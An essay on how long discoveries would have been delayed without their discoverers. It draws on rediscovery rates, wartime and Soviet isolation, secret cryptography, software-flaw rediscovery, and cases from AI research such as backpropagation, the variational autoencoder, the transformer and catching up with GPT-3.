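When the rates differ, averaging them before converting to a wait always underestimates the mean wait, because the slow ideas lengthen it far more than the fast ones shorten it. This error is hard to detect from the known multiples. In the first year, the fast half produces ten rediscoveries for every one from the slow half, so a study of multiples mostly covers ideas with a ten-year wait.

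The mix of missing results also changes over time. After 20 years, 47% of these results are still missing, and 87% of those belong to the slow half. The chance of finding a randomly chosen missing result has therefore dropped from 5.5% a year to about 2.2%, even though no individual result has become harder to find.

Rates certainly differ between results, since promising projects attract more teams, as Hill and Stein found for proteins. Using an average rate therefore overestimates the wait for a result that many people could see was valuable, and underestimates the mean wait across all results. The mean is also sensitive to a few very low rates. If one result in a hundred has a rate of 0.01% a year, that result alone adds a century to the mean. The time by which half the results have been found (about 17 years in the example above) and the share still missing after 20 years are much less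 sensitive.

### Rivals who leave no record

The gaps between famous co-discoverers are often short, but they don't necessarily equal the time the world would have waited without the winner. Bell beat Gray to the patent office by a few hours, and the protein teams in Irvine and Leiden were a week apart.

This is a mistake because publication prevents later rediscoveries. Suppose the rediscovery rate is 3% a year and everyone publishes a year after making a discovery. A rival who would have finished later than that reads the answer and does something else. The rivals on record are therefore all less than a year behind, and about six months behind on average, while the true mean wait is 33 years. Statisticians call this *censoring*. The average gap between known co-discoverers is almost useless for estimating the delay and makes it look far too short. Dividing the number of rivals by the time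 during which they could have appeared, as in the formula with $N$ and $w$, avoids this mistake.

That formula still undercounts the people who would have made the discovery. It misses people whose projects were unfinished or abandoned, as in Hill and Stein's protein races, and people who would have started later if the problem had remained open, such as a student who needed a thesis topic. These omissions make the measured rate too low and the estimated wait too long.

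The losers' publication dates are also a poor measure of the delay, because they are later than the dates on which the losers would have reached the original result. Teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival scooped them took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams scooped after depositing. They used some of that time to add structures and to study what the protein does.

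Clancy's upper estimate that 8% of patents are reinvented within a decade comes to about 0.8% a year, or a mean wait of more than a century. But the patent record has the same gap, and the true rate could be much higher if existing patents deter other inventors from applying. In one test of deterrence that Clancy describes, applications that clashed with a pending patent fell by 5 to 15% when the US patent office began publishing applications 18 months after filing. The effect is modest, but it covers only the extra months of disclosure and gives little information about inventors who already knew to stay away.

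Occasionally, people keep rediscovering a result long after it has been published. *Re-inventing Willis* traces several examples from mathematics. One is the *branching process*, which describes how a family line grows or dies out when each member has a random number of children. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot had it by 1847, and six more groups found it between 1873 and 1944. Six rediscoveries in about a century is a rate of about 6% a year, or a mean wait of about 16 years. That rate doesn't apply to mathematics in general, because these examples were chosen for having been rediscovered.

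### Rates that rise or fall

The century average also obscures a large increase in the rate, from roughly 1% a year to about 20%. Only one of the six rediscoveries came in the first 75 years, and the other five came between 1922 and 1944, as researchers in genetics, electronics, polymer chemistry and nuclear physics began to need the same mathematics.

When the rate changes, the chance that a result is still missing after $t$ years becomes

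$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_t),$$

with a separate rate for each year. Suppose a problem has a 1% chance of falling each year until a new instrument arrives in ten years' time and raises the chance to 30%. The constant-rate formula gives a wait of 100 years, but the true mean is under 13. Discoveries that depend on a tool already on its way are much easier to replace than they look from the number of people working on them now.

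A falling rate has the opposite effect. If the chance that someone finds a result is 10% a year for the five years its topic is fashionable, then drops to 1%, the mean wait is 63 years instead of 10. Clancy raises both possibilities and doesn't choose between them. Rising rates are probably more common for results that later work keeps encountering, since a growing field has more and more reasons to look for them. Falling rates seem more likely for side topics, where a result can remain undiscovered because nobody has a reason to return to the topic.

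### Were the rivals independent, and did they find the same thing?

Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock each developed a process for vulcanizing rubber, which makes it keep its shape in heat and cold, but Hancock apparently began only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Without Goodyear, he might not have started. Brian Potter (2025) uses this case in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* to warn that copying can be mistaken for independent discovery. Counting copies as independent discoveries raises the measured rate of duplication and makes the expected delay look too short. Counting two papers by the same team has the same effect. Almost half of the papers that Kim and colleagues identified as simultaneous discoveries were of this kind, and including them would cut the estimated delay almost in half.

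However, a test of independence that excludes every second paper citing the first can exclude real rivals. In Hill and Stein's races, a third of the scooped papers cite the winner, even though their teams had deposited a finished structure before the winner's became public. The figure is 64% among papers that came out more than eight months behind, because their teams had time to read the winning paper and cite it. Excluding scooped papers that cite the winner would overstate the delay.

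The estimate also depends on how broadly one describes the result. Potter found that, of about 190 major inventions between 1800 and 1970, 105 had a multiple of some kind, counting people who had only described a workable idea or had tried seriously and failed. Only 72 had a multiple if just successes and near-successes are counted. If every rival had been within ten years of the inventor (some were much further away), the broad count would imply a duplication rate of about 8% a year and an expected wait of 13 years, and the narrow count would imply about 5% and 21 years.

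The broad count includes cases like the transistor. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a similar device in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs had a working one, but he almost certainly couldn't have built it with the materials of the time. Without the Bell Labs team, the world would have had the idea on paper but no transistors. Potter reasonably includes such cases because they bear on whether somebody else would eventually have made the invention, but a patent for something nobody can build is weak evidence that a working version was near.

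Even in structural biology, two discoveries can be more or less the same. Michaël Bikard makes this point about pairs of papers in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine: "some paper twins are more identical than others". Hill and Stein count two proteins as the same if their amino acid sequences are at least 50% similar. Requiring identical sequences would give fewer races and a longer expected delay. For many purposes the looser standard is the right one, since researchers can often use one structure to work out that of a similar protein. The delay is longer for someone who needs the structure of that exact protein.

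### Dating the prerequisites instead

Another way to estimate a delay, which doesn't require rivals, is to count the years between when the last thing a discovery required became available and when somebody made the discovery. A short gap suggests that people were quick to take such opportunities, so someone else would probably have made the discovery soon, while a long gap suggests that few people were looking.

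Potter tried this on the same list of inventions in a second essay, *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, which the blog (Roughly) Daily excerpts. He asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the earliest date at which someone could plausibly have made each invention and the earliest at which making it would have been straightforward. For 90% of the 166 inventions that Claude dated, the straightforward date was at most 50 years before the actual one, and for more than half it was at most ten. The waits were shorter for later inventions, with all 60 of those made after 1900 coming within 50 years of the straightforward date and three quarters within ten.

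These waits don't fit a single constant rate. If half of them end within ten years, the share still going should halve every decade, leaving about 3% after 50 years. The actual share is 10%, which is consistent with a mixture of fast and slow ideas. Potter thinks some inventions, such as the safety pin, would have been useful much earlier but didn't occur to anyone. Long waits are probably even more common than this, because a list of inventions can't include anything that has been possible since 1850 but that nobody has thought of yet.

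The gap measures how long it took someone to make the discovery, which can be very different from how much longer it would have taken someone else. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, an online history of the laser, scientists could have built a laser in the 1930s. Its predecessor, the maser, which amplifies microwaves instead of light, was not built until 1954, and the first laser followed in 1960. Yet the maser would hardly have been delayed without Charles Townes, the American physicist who led the team that built it. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were working on the same thing in Moscow, and the three men shared a Nobel Prize. The long gap followed by a close race suggests that the rate had risen sharply. Wartime radar had trained many physicists to work with microwaves, and the American armed services kept paying university laboratories to continue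 the work after the war. If the list of prerequisites had included those people and that money, the gap would have been much shorter.

Hindsight affects what we put on the list. *Interactions Between Laser Science and Technology* raises the question of why the laser took so long with the words "Knowing now the simplicity of some lasers", but nobody in 1935 knew that some lasers could be simple. Once a working design exists, it is easy to list its parts and overlook how hard it was to guess which parts, out of thousands, to combine.

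Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, tried to make the judgement more disciplined. They call a discovery *postmature* if its field is surprised that it didn't come sooner. They also require that scientists had the methods to make it earlier, could have understood it, and could have seen why it mattered. Zuckerman, a sociologist, and Lederberg examined a discovery that Lederberg had made with Edward Tatum in 1946, that bacteria can combine genes from two parents, a form of sex. The experiment needed a way to pick out rare offspring that had inherited traits from both parents, and by 1908, 38 years earlier, another researcher had used drug resistance to mark microbes in the necessary way.

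Their explanation is that hardly anyone asked the question. Bacteriologists had classified bacteria as "fission fungi" since 1875, believing that they reproduce only by splitting, and blamed apparent variation on contaminated cultures. Bacteriologists were mostly interested in disease, while geneticists preferred larger organisms whose offspring they could see. The two authors admit that calling a discovery postmature is "a matter of retrospective conjecture".

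A letter Zuckerman received the next month shows how far off such a conjecture can be. The biologist Howard Adler (1987) asked why the article had left out Sherman and Winge, whose *Attempts to Reveal Sex in Bacteria* (1937) reported experiments from 1927 and earlier. Their concepts and methods were close to the ones that later worked. Adler thought they failed mainly because they chose the wrong strains and genetic markers, which could easily have happened to Lederberg and Tatum too.

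So at least one team had asked the question and had been unlucky. Lederberg and Tatum used *E. coli*, and Zuckerman and Lederberg report that only about 5% of its strains show any recombination with the techniques of 1946. A team that picked one strain at random would have failed 19 times out of 20, however good its idea. If one such team had tried every ten years, the rediscovery rate would have been 0.5% a year and the mean wait 200 years, even though the experiment was technically possible the whole time.

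## What happened when scientists were isolated, kept results secret or died?

Most rivals stop working on a discovery once it is published, so how long they would have taken is rarely known. Occasionally, war, secrecy or neglect keeps them from learning of it, and they go on working. If they eventually find the same thing, the gap between the two dates is close to the counterfactual delay, which a rediscovery rate can only estimate. There are few such cases, and information leaked across most of the barriers.

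### The First World War

A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library before 1914, and about 500 days in 1917. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) calculated these delays in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* from the dates librarians stamped on each issue. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, the Allied side kept scientists from Germany and its former allies out of most international meetings, and formally ended this boycott only in 1926.

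To see whether the two sides had stopped reading each other's work, the three economists examined 35,126 papers from leading journals. For each paper, they calculated what share of its references to work from the previous five years went to authors at home, in friendly foreign countries and in enemy countries. After 1914 the enemy share fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85%.

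That figure combines a loss of enemy citations with a gain in home citations, so it can exceed 100%. On the same measure, citations to the top 1% of enemy research fell by 131%. Since the three shares add up to almost one, the estimates imply that the share of citations going to recent enemy work roughly halved, from about 26% to about 13%, while the home share rose by about ten points. Ignorance explains the drop in enemy citations better than hostility does, because scientists didn't cut back on citing the enemy's prewar papers.

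If discoveries were inevitable once the necessary knowledge existed, two groups with the same knowledge in 1914 should have kept finding much the same things. Iaria and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing paper titles. They used *latent semantic analysis*, which treats words as related if they tend to appear in similar contexts, such as "manifold" and "topology". For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from each side. After 1914, similarity to enemy papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to home papers, and it began to recover only in the 1920s. Leaving out chemistry, the science most involved in making weapons, hardly changed the result. Papers from neutral countries showed no such drift.

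This is good evidence against a strong version of inevitability, at least over a few years, but it doesn't show whether either side missed any particular discovery. Before the war, two papers might have had similar titles because one replied to the other. When the journals stopped arriving, the replies would have stopped too, even if both sides kept making the same major discoveries.

The study's findings on productivity are evidence of how much missing results slow a field (the pass-through). American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, and 32% of their citations to leading work went to the enemy side. American biologists had relied more on American work. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output in top journals fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of foreign research as for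 those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. These losses should have been much smaller if the Americans could have quickly made the missing German discoveries themselves.

### Mathematics behind the Iron Curtain

Soviet mathematicians were cut off for far longer. Between 1922 and 1992 their government controlled, with varying strictness, whom they could write to, where they could travel and where they could publish. Borjas and Doran (2012) show in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that Soviet and American mathematicians' interests had diverged widely by the late 1980s. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one. In statistics, they published only 0.06 papers for every American one.

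Some of the gaps lasted for decades. In the 1950s John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard developed key ideas about manifolds, which are curved spaces with any number of dimensions. Their students and collaborators built a large body of work on these ideas, and Borjas and Doran write that nobody in the Soviet Union ever replicated it. Andrey Kolmogorov founded a school at Moscow State University that attracted the teenage Vladimir Arnold in the 1950s. American mathematicians studied the school's subjects, such as the mathematics of mechanical systems, much less than their numbers would suggest.

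In 1990, Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems, and expected the two of them to solve it together. Diaconis had lacked a whole set of methods rather than one finished theorem.

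A country with thousands of mathematicians can therefore go for decades without developing an area that another country knows well. We can't infer from these examples how often that happens, because Borjas and Doran picked them to illustrate the differences. A country may also neglect an area for reasons other than difficulty. Lawrence Shepp, who worked for many years at Bell Labs, told Borjas and Doran that Soviet mathematicians avoided statistics because working with sensitive official data was politically dangerous.

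The barrier was also incomplete. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, although Soviet authors often saved their best work for books, which publishers rarely translated. Translated work could also go unnoticed. In January 1962, NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had already found the belt in 1959, and American scientists could have read about it in translated journals in 1960 and 1961.

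After 1990, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. Their citations to Soviet papers written before the collapse rose 40% above the earlier trend, so they were evidently finding useful work they had missed. It is less clear whether any of it was central. Clancy notes that the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. This could mean that the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or that both sides had found them independently. He suggests checking how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never left the country have a Western equivalent, which would be a much better test than counting papers.

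### Discoveries kept secret

Secret work on cryptography provides more exact dates. Until the 1970s, almost everyone assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secure messages. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, assumed so too and saw no reason to look for something "so clearly impossible". Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report. It proposed that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line, to hide the speech from eavesdroppers, and then subtract it. Ellis realised that the recipient could take part in the encryption, and one night he proved in a few minutes that secure messages without a shared secret were possible in theory. He wrote this up in an internal report in January 1970.

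Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, $P$ and $Q$, and gives out only their product $N$. Anyone can then encrypt a message $M$, written as a number, by calculating

$$C = M^N \bmod N,$$

which is the remainder when $M^N$ is divided by $N$. Turning $C$ back into $M$ is easy for someone who knows $P$ and $Q$, but an eavesdropper would have to work them out from $N$, which is very hard if they are large enough.

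Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key in public. Both know a base $x$ and a modulus $q$. One picks a secret number $a$ and sends $x^a \bmod q$, and the other picks a secret number $b$ and sends $x^b \bmod q$. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, modulo $q$, so both end up with $x^{ab} \bmod q$, which neither of them sent.

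Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography openly in 1976, and that November published the same key exchange as Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA algorithm, which includes Cocks's method as a special case. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ didn't disclose that work until 1997.

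IBM kept a secret of this kind for longer. In the early 1970s it designed the cipher that became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known since at least 1974 about a powerful way of breaking ciphers, now called *differential cryptanalysis*. After discussions with the US National Security Agency, the team kept the technique secret because it would work against many other ciphers.

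The attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes each message with the secret key using the operation XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If $a$ and $b$ are bits from the two messages and $k$ is a bit of the key, then

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b,$$

so the key drops out of the difference. The attacker can then predict how the difference will probably change over the cipher's sixteen rounds, and can deduce bits of the key from the pairs that come out as predicted. IBM's defence was to choose the cipher's lookup tables so that any such prediction would have at most a one in four chance of holding at each table it affected. These chances multiply, which makes a prediction for the whole cipher very unlikely to hold.

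Coppersmith helped design DES, so he had an interest in its reputation, but the cipher's design supports his account. The attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir eventually published needs about 160 trillion chosen messages to break DES, and outside researchers had already inferred several of the design rules by studying the tables.

| Idea | Known in secret | Known openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | 1976 | about 6 years |
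| Encryption using the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | a little over 3 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | after January 1974, written up in August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to under 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | about 14 to 16 years |

The first two rows suggest that asking the question took longer than answering it. After Diffie and Hellman posed the problem in public, Rivest and his colleagues found a practical method in less than a year. GCHQ, where far fewer people knew about the problem, took nearly four years. The open researchers also developed another kind of public-key system that, according to Ellis, nobody at GCHQ had anticipated. Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented it in 1977 and based it on the puzzle of finding which items exactly fill a knapsack, but it later turned out to be weak.

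After more than a decade without open progress on differential cryptanalysis, several people discovered it at almost the same time. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Biham and Shamir began their own investigation. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir did. Biham and Shamir say in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL motivated the first version of their attack. IBM had secretly discovered the technique earlier and strengthened DES against it, so anyone who experimented on DES, the best-known public cipher, would have seen few encouraging results. IBM's secret work may therefore have delayed the rediscovery.

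These gaps are probably shorter than the typical gap for secret discoveries. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only after it has clearly stopped being useful, and a secret can stop being useful when someone rediscovers it openly. If GCHQ or IBM found something in 1974 that nobody else has found since, it is presumably still secret and so can't appear in the table.

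### How often do people find the same software flaw?

Software security provides thousands of tests of whether other people will find what one person has found and kept secret. A flaw stays in a program until someone fixes it, so others can still discover it if the first finder keeps quiet. It is also fairly easy to tell whether two people have found the same flaw. Governments want to know how often this happens because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret for spying leaves its own citizens exposed if criminals also find it.

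Two studies in 2017 gave apparently different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart at the think tank RAND, used a private stock of *zero-day* flaws, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. Ablon and Bogart checked which of about 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016 had since become public. The result was 5.7% a year, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, the slides for a joint talk by Ablon and Herr, who worked on the other study.

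In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws from software developers' records and found that 12.7% had come from at least two independent finders. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. These figures are corrected from a first version, in which Herr and Schneier (2017) soon acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. Many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome had come from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw several times. The revised rates for Chrome and Firefox are about three percentage points lower.

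The 12.7% is the share of flaws that a second person ever reported, not a yearly rate. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second reports came within a month of the first. About 6.5% of Chrome's flaws therefore had a second finder within a month, a higher share than RAND found in a whole year. At that pace, 55% would have had one within a year, but the pace slowed, partly because nobody can find a flaw again once the developer has fixed it, and probably also because several people tend to find the easiest flaws at about the same time.

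The two studies also looked at different flaws and different finders. Many people search popular programs such as Chrome, often for a reward, and the developer sees all their reports. RAND could only see rediscoveries that became public, so it would have missed it if a second intelligence agency had found one of the flaws and kept it secret. Ablon said in a presentation of the study that comparing several private collections would have been ideal. Skilled groups may also hold flaws that ordinary bug hunters rarely find. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency can combine several difficult flaws into a working attack, while less capable groups have to wait for one they can use immediately.

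RAND's figures don't fit a constant rate. At 5.7% a year, 56% of the flaws should have been rediscovered after 14 years, but CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports 40%. A mixture of easy and hard flaws would explain some of the difference, as would flaws that were added to the collection late and had less time to be found. The study also puts the average life of a flaw at 6.9 years, which at a constant rate would mean that about 14% disappear each year. Some may disappear because a programmer rewrites the code without noticing them. Boeck, a critic of the study, calls an assumption behind the 5.7% "very dubious" and suspects that owners of such data share them only when they expect to like the result. The 5.7% is probably best treated as a rough figure for one unusual collection.

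The rate at which people find a single flaw can be uneven. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within a few days of each other.

### Mendel's 34 years

Gregor Mendel's work on heredity followed the same pattern over a much longer time. Mendel crossed tall pea plants with short ones and found that the first generation was all tall, but about a quarter of the next was short. He explained this by proposing that each plant carries two hereditary factors for height, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. Scientists neglected his 1866 paper until 1900, when the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak all reported similar results within a few months of each other.

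At a constant rediscovery rate of 3% a year, a 34-year gap would happen about a third of the time, so the gap isn't surprising by itself. But at that rate, the chance of three rediscoveries in any given year is a few in a million, so the rate must have risen. By 1900 biologists knew far more about cell division and fertilisation than they had in 1866, and more of them were experimenting with hybrids. The three rediscoveries may also not have been fully independent. Historians still argue about whether de Vries had understood the ratios before he read Mendel's paper, and how well Tschermak understood them.

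If we take the rediscovery at face value, Mendel's counterfactual delay was 34 years, about as long as any well-documented case. Yet the pass-through was close to zero, because hardly anyone used the laws during those years. Genetics would probably still have begun around 1900 without him. After the rediscovery, Correns named the law after him, and the English biologist William Bateson, who became its leading advocate, had Mendel's paper translated. The paper gave the new field a large and careful set of experiments, which may have saved its first researchers some work.

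Mendel's case also shows why a long delay before rediscovery is weak evidence of a large contribution. Others may not repeat a discovery far ahead of its time until someone can use it.

### When scientists leave or die

GCHQ kept ideas secret while the people who had them continued working. When a scientist dies, by contrast, colleagues keep the published ideas but lose the scientist's future work. Studies of dead or exiled scientists therefore mostly measure how replaceable a person is to the people around them. They provide much less evidence about how long someone else would have taken to make a particular discovery.

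In the 1930s, the Nazi government drove many leading scientists out of German universities. Fabian Waldinger, who co-wrote the study of wartime science, examined what happened to the people they left behind. As Borjas and Doran summarise the results, he found in 2010 that the scientists' doctoral students suffered from losing their supervisors, but in 2012 that the scientists' departmental colleagues became no less productive. This may be because students depend on one supervisor for guidance, while professors in the same department may work on different topics.

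Like the students, co-authors do worse after losing a collaborator. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that when leading life scientists died, their collaborators became less productive. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) found in American tax and patent records that after an inventor died young, the surviving co-inventors earned less and produced less valuable patents for years. People who work together for a long time evidently build up something that a new partner can't quickly replace.

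The effect on a whole field can be the opposite. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields in which eminent life scientists were working when they died. Afterwards, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The three economists think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leading figure while that person was alive.

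The outsiders' papers drew on a different literature, so their discoveries were probably different from the ones the dead scientist would have made. A field can recover its output, or even improve, while the results its leader was working towards stay missing for a long time. Nobody knows what those results were, so it's impossible to check when they turned up.

Borjas and Doran studied the opposite case, a sudden arrival of talented people, when 336 Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after the Soviet collapse. The émigrés published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about 7 for the Americans already there. Over the same period, Americans whose interests fully matched those of Soviet mathematicians published about two fewer papers each than Americans whose interests were unrelated. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the Americans' lost output,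 but there is no evidence that they greatly increased total output.

The likely reason is that the number of university posts didn't grow to match. Émigrés, counting other eastern Europeans, took 15% of the new permanent or potentially permanent posts in 1991–92, and unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12%. As with the charity doctor, much of what the newcomers added came at the expense of the people they displaced. But the number of papers is a poor measure of what mathematics gained. If an American wrote one paper fewer and an émigré wrote one more, using methods unknown in the country, the total stayed the same but American mathematicians still learned methods they had lacked for decades.

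## How soon do other groups match an advance in AI capabilities?

AI researchers read each other's papers within days and try out each other's products. They are rarely cut off from one another as wartime chemists were, so when one group matches another's advance, it is often hard to tell how much the second group could have done alone. It may have made the same discovery independently, replicated a published method, or worked out how to rebuild a system after seeing only a demonstration. It may also have trained its own model on the outputs of a rival's, which people in the field loosely call *distillation*.

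Only independent discovery is direct evidence of how replaceable the leading group was. Replication, rebuilding and distillation show only how long other groups took to match the advance. That lag can be much shorter than the counterfactual delay, which is how much later the advance would have come without the leading group. It can also be longer, because a group close to a result may see little point in finishing once it can read or rent someone else's.

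### Machine learning's own multiples

*Backpropagation* is the method that trains nearly all neural networks. A network passes its input through layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training requires knowing how a small change in each weight would change the final error $E$. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each. Backpropagation starts from the error and works back through the layers. If a layer turns its input $h_{l-1}$ into $h_l = f(W_l h_{l-1})$, where $W_l$ holds its weights, the chain rule of calculus gives

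$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial h_{l-1}} = W_l^{\top}\left(f'(W_l h_{l-1}) \odot \frac{\partial E}{\partial h_l}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. One backward pass therefore provides what is needed to adjust every weight.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method behind backpropagation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 Harvard thesis and applied it to neural networks in the early 1980s. David Parker and Yann LeCun each had a version for neural networks by 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known one in 1986. Without Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, the field would have had the algorithm just as early. But their paper also showed that a network trained this way forms useful internal representations of its data, and this result probably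 did more than the algorithm itself to win people over.

The *variational autoencoder*, which learns to generate data such as images, is a cleaner case. One network compresses each image into a few random numbers $z$, and another tries to rebuild the image from them. Backpropagation can't pass through a random draw, so the inventors wrote the draw as

$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where the first network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise from a fixed distribution. The randomness then no longer depends on anything the network has to learn.

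Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted this idea on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind in London posted it on 16 January 2014. Kingma and Welling later acknowledged that the DeepMind team had worked independently, and 27 days would hardly have been enough to copy the idea, run the experiments and write a paper. Without Kingma and Welling, the idea would therefore have appeared about a month later. Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla published the same trick later in 2014, so it would probably have appeared that year without either group.

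Competitions encourage this kind of coincidence. In the 2014 ImageNet image recognition contest, teams from Google and the University of Oxford took the top two places in classification with networks of about 20 layers, up from eight in the 2012 winner. The Oxford team wrote that Google had developed its network independently. Both teams were extending the same earlier design to do better on the same test, and contributions like these are easy to replace.

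### Is the transformer a singleton?

Eight researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017, and nobody else is known to have arrived at the same design. Most language systems then used the *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), which processes text one word at a time. A transformer uses a mechanism called *attention* to relate each word directly to the others, so a computer can process a whole passage at once during training.

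Other groups were close to developing the transformer. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation in September 2014, and DeepMind researchers published a similar mechanism within two months. DeepMind built a translation system that didn't read word by word in 2016, and Facebook built another in May 2017. Both used convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, and Facebook's also applied attention in every layer of the part that writes the translation. The remaining step was to replace the convolutions with attention. Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that one of his 1991 designs was equivalent to a simplified transformer, although nobody had built a large language model with it.

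However, Facebook's team had all the main ingredients and chose a different design. The last step looks easy in hindsight, as it does with the laser. We also can't observe how long other groups would have taken to find the transformer, because by the end of 2018 OpenAI and Google had both built prominent language models on it and no one else had a reason to keep looking. A delay of one to three years seems more likely than a decade, but that is a guess based on how close other groups were.

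### Has anyone counted?

The cases above are famous, so they share the weakness of Merton's lists. *Position* (2024), which urges machine-learning researchers to publish their negative results, argues that the field is now so crowded that people inevitably study the same problems and reach similar conclusions. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) found far less duplication than this suggests.

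Huang studied 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. He used the method Kim and colleagues had applied to physics, which looks for pairs of papers that later researchers use in the same way. The first search found 483,809 pairs from the same year, but most matched only because the papers had very few citations. Huang then required the papers in each pair to have different authors and at least three citations each from within the conference, which left 334 pairs. Of the 162 pairs in which both papers had a clear topic, four were on the same topic. Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics, possibly because researchers post their papers online so early that a rival cites the idea before finishing an independent version.

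This count can't support much of a conclusion, and nobody yet has a usable rediscovery rate for machine learning. The count would have missed the variational autoencoder even if it had gone back to 2014, because the Amsterdam group presented its paper at ICLR and the DeepMind group at a different conference. Huang also found that 71% of rejected submissions never reappeared in any indexed outlet, and these could easily include scooped papers. He describes only one same-topic pair as confirmed. One paper is about which lengths matter when a robot fits objects together and the other is a benchmark for safe handling by robot hands, so judging by their titles, they are not the same discovery.

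### Catching up with GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

The time other groups take to match an advance is much better documented. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces how other groups came to have similar models. DeepMind had a better one, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3 and release an equally good open model, OPT-175B, which came out after 23 months, in May 2022. Researchers still had to apply for access to its weights.

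The two lags differ because the followers faced different obstacles. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute. Cottier thinks they were slow mainly because they didn't realise how useful such a model would be and how predictably language models improve with size. For everyone else, the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. He estimates that a typical project of this kind spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81.

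Money could partly substitute for skill. Cottier estimates that a group with about $10 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 using four people who had two years of relevant experience between them, but that a group with $2 million would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

A group that wanted a model equivalent to GPT-3, and could rent GPT-3 from OpenAI in the meantime, also had good reason to wait for some of the 23 months, because training was becoming less expensive. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, partly because chips had improved and better software and advice had become public.

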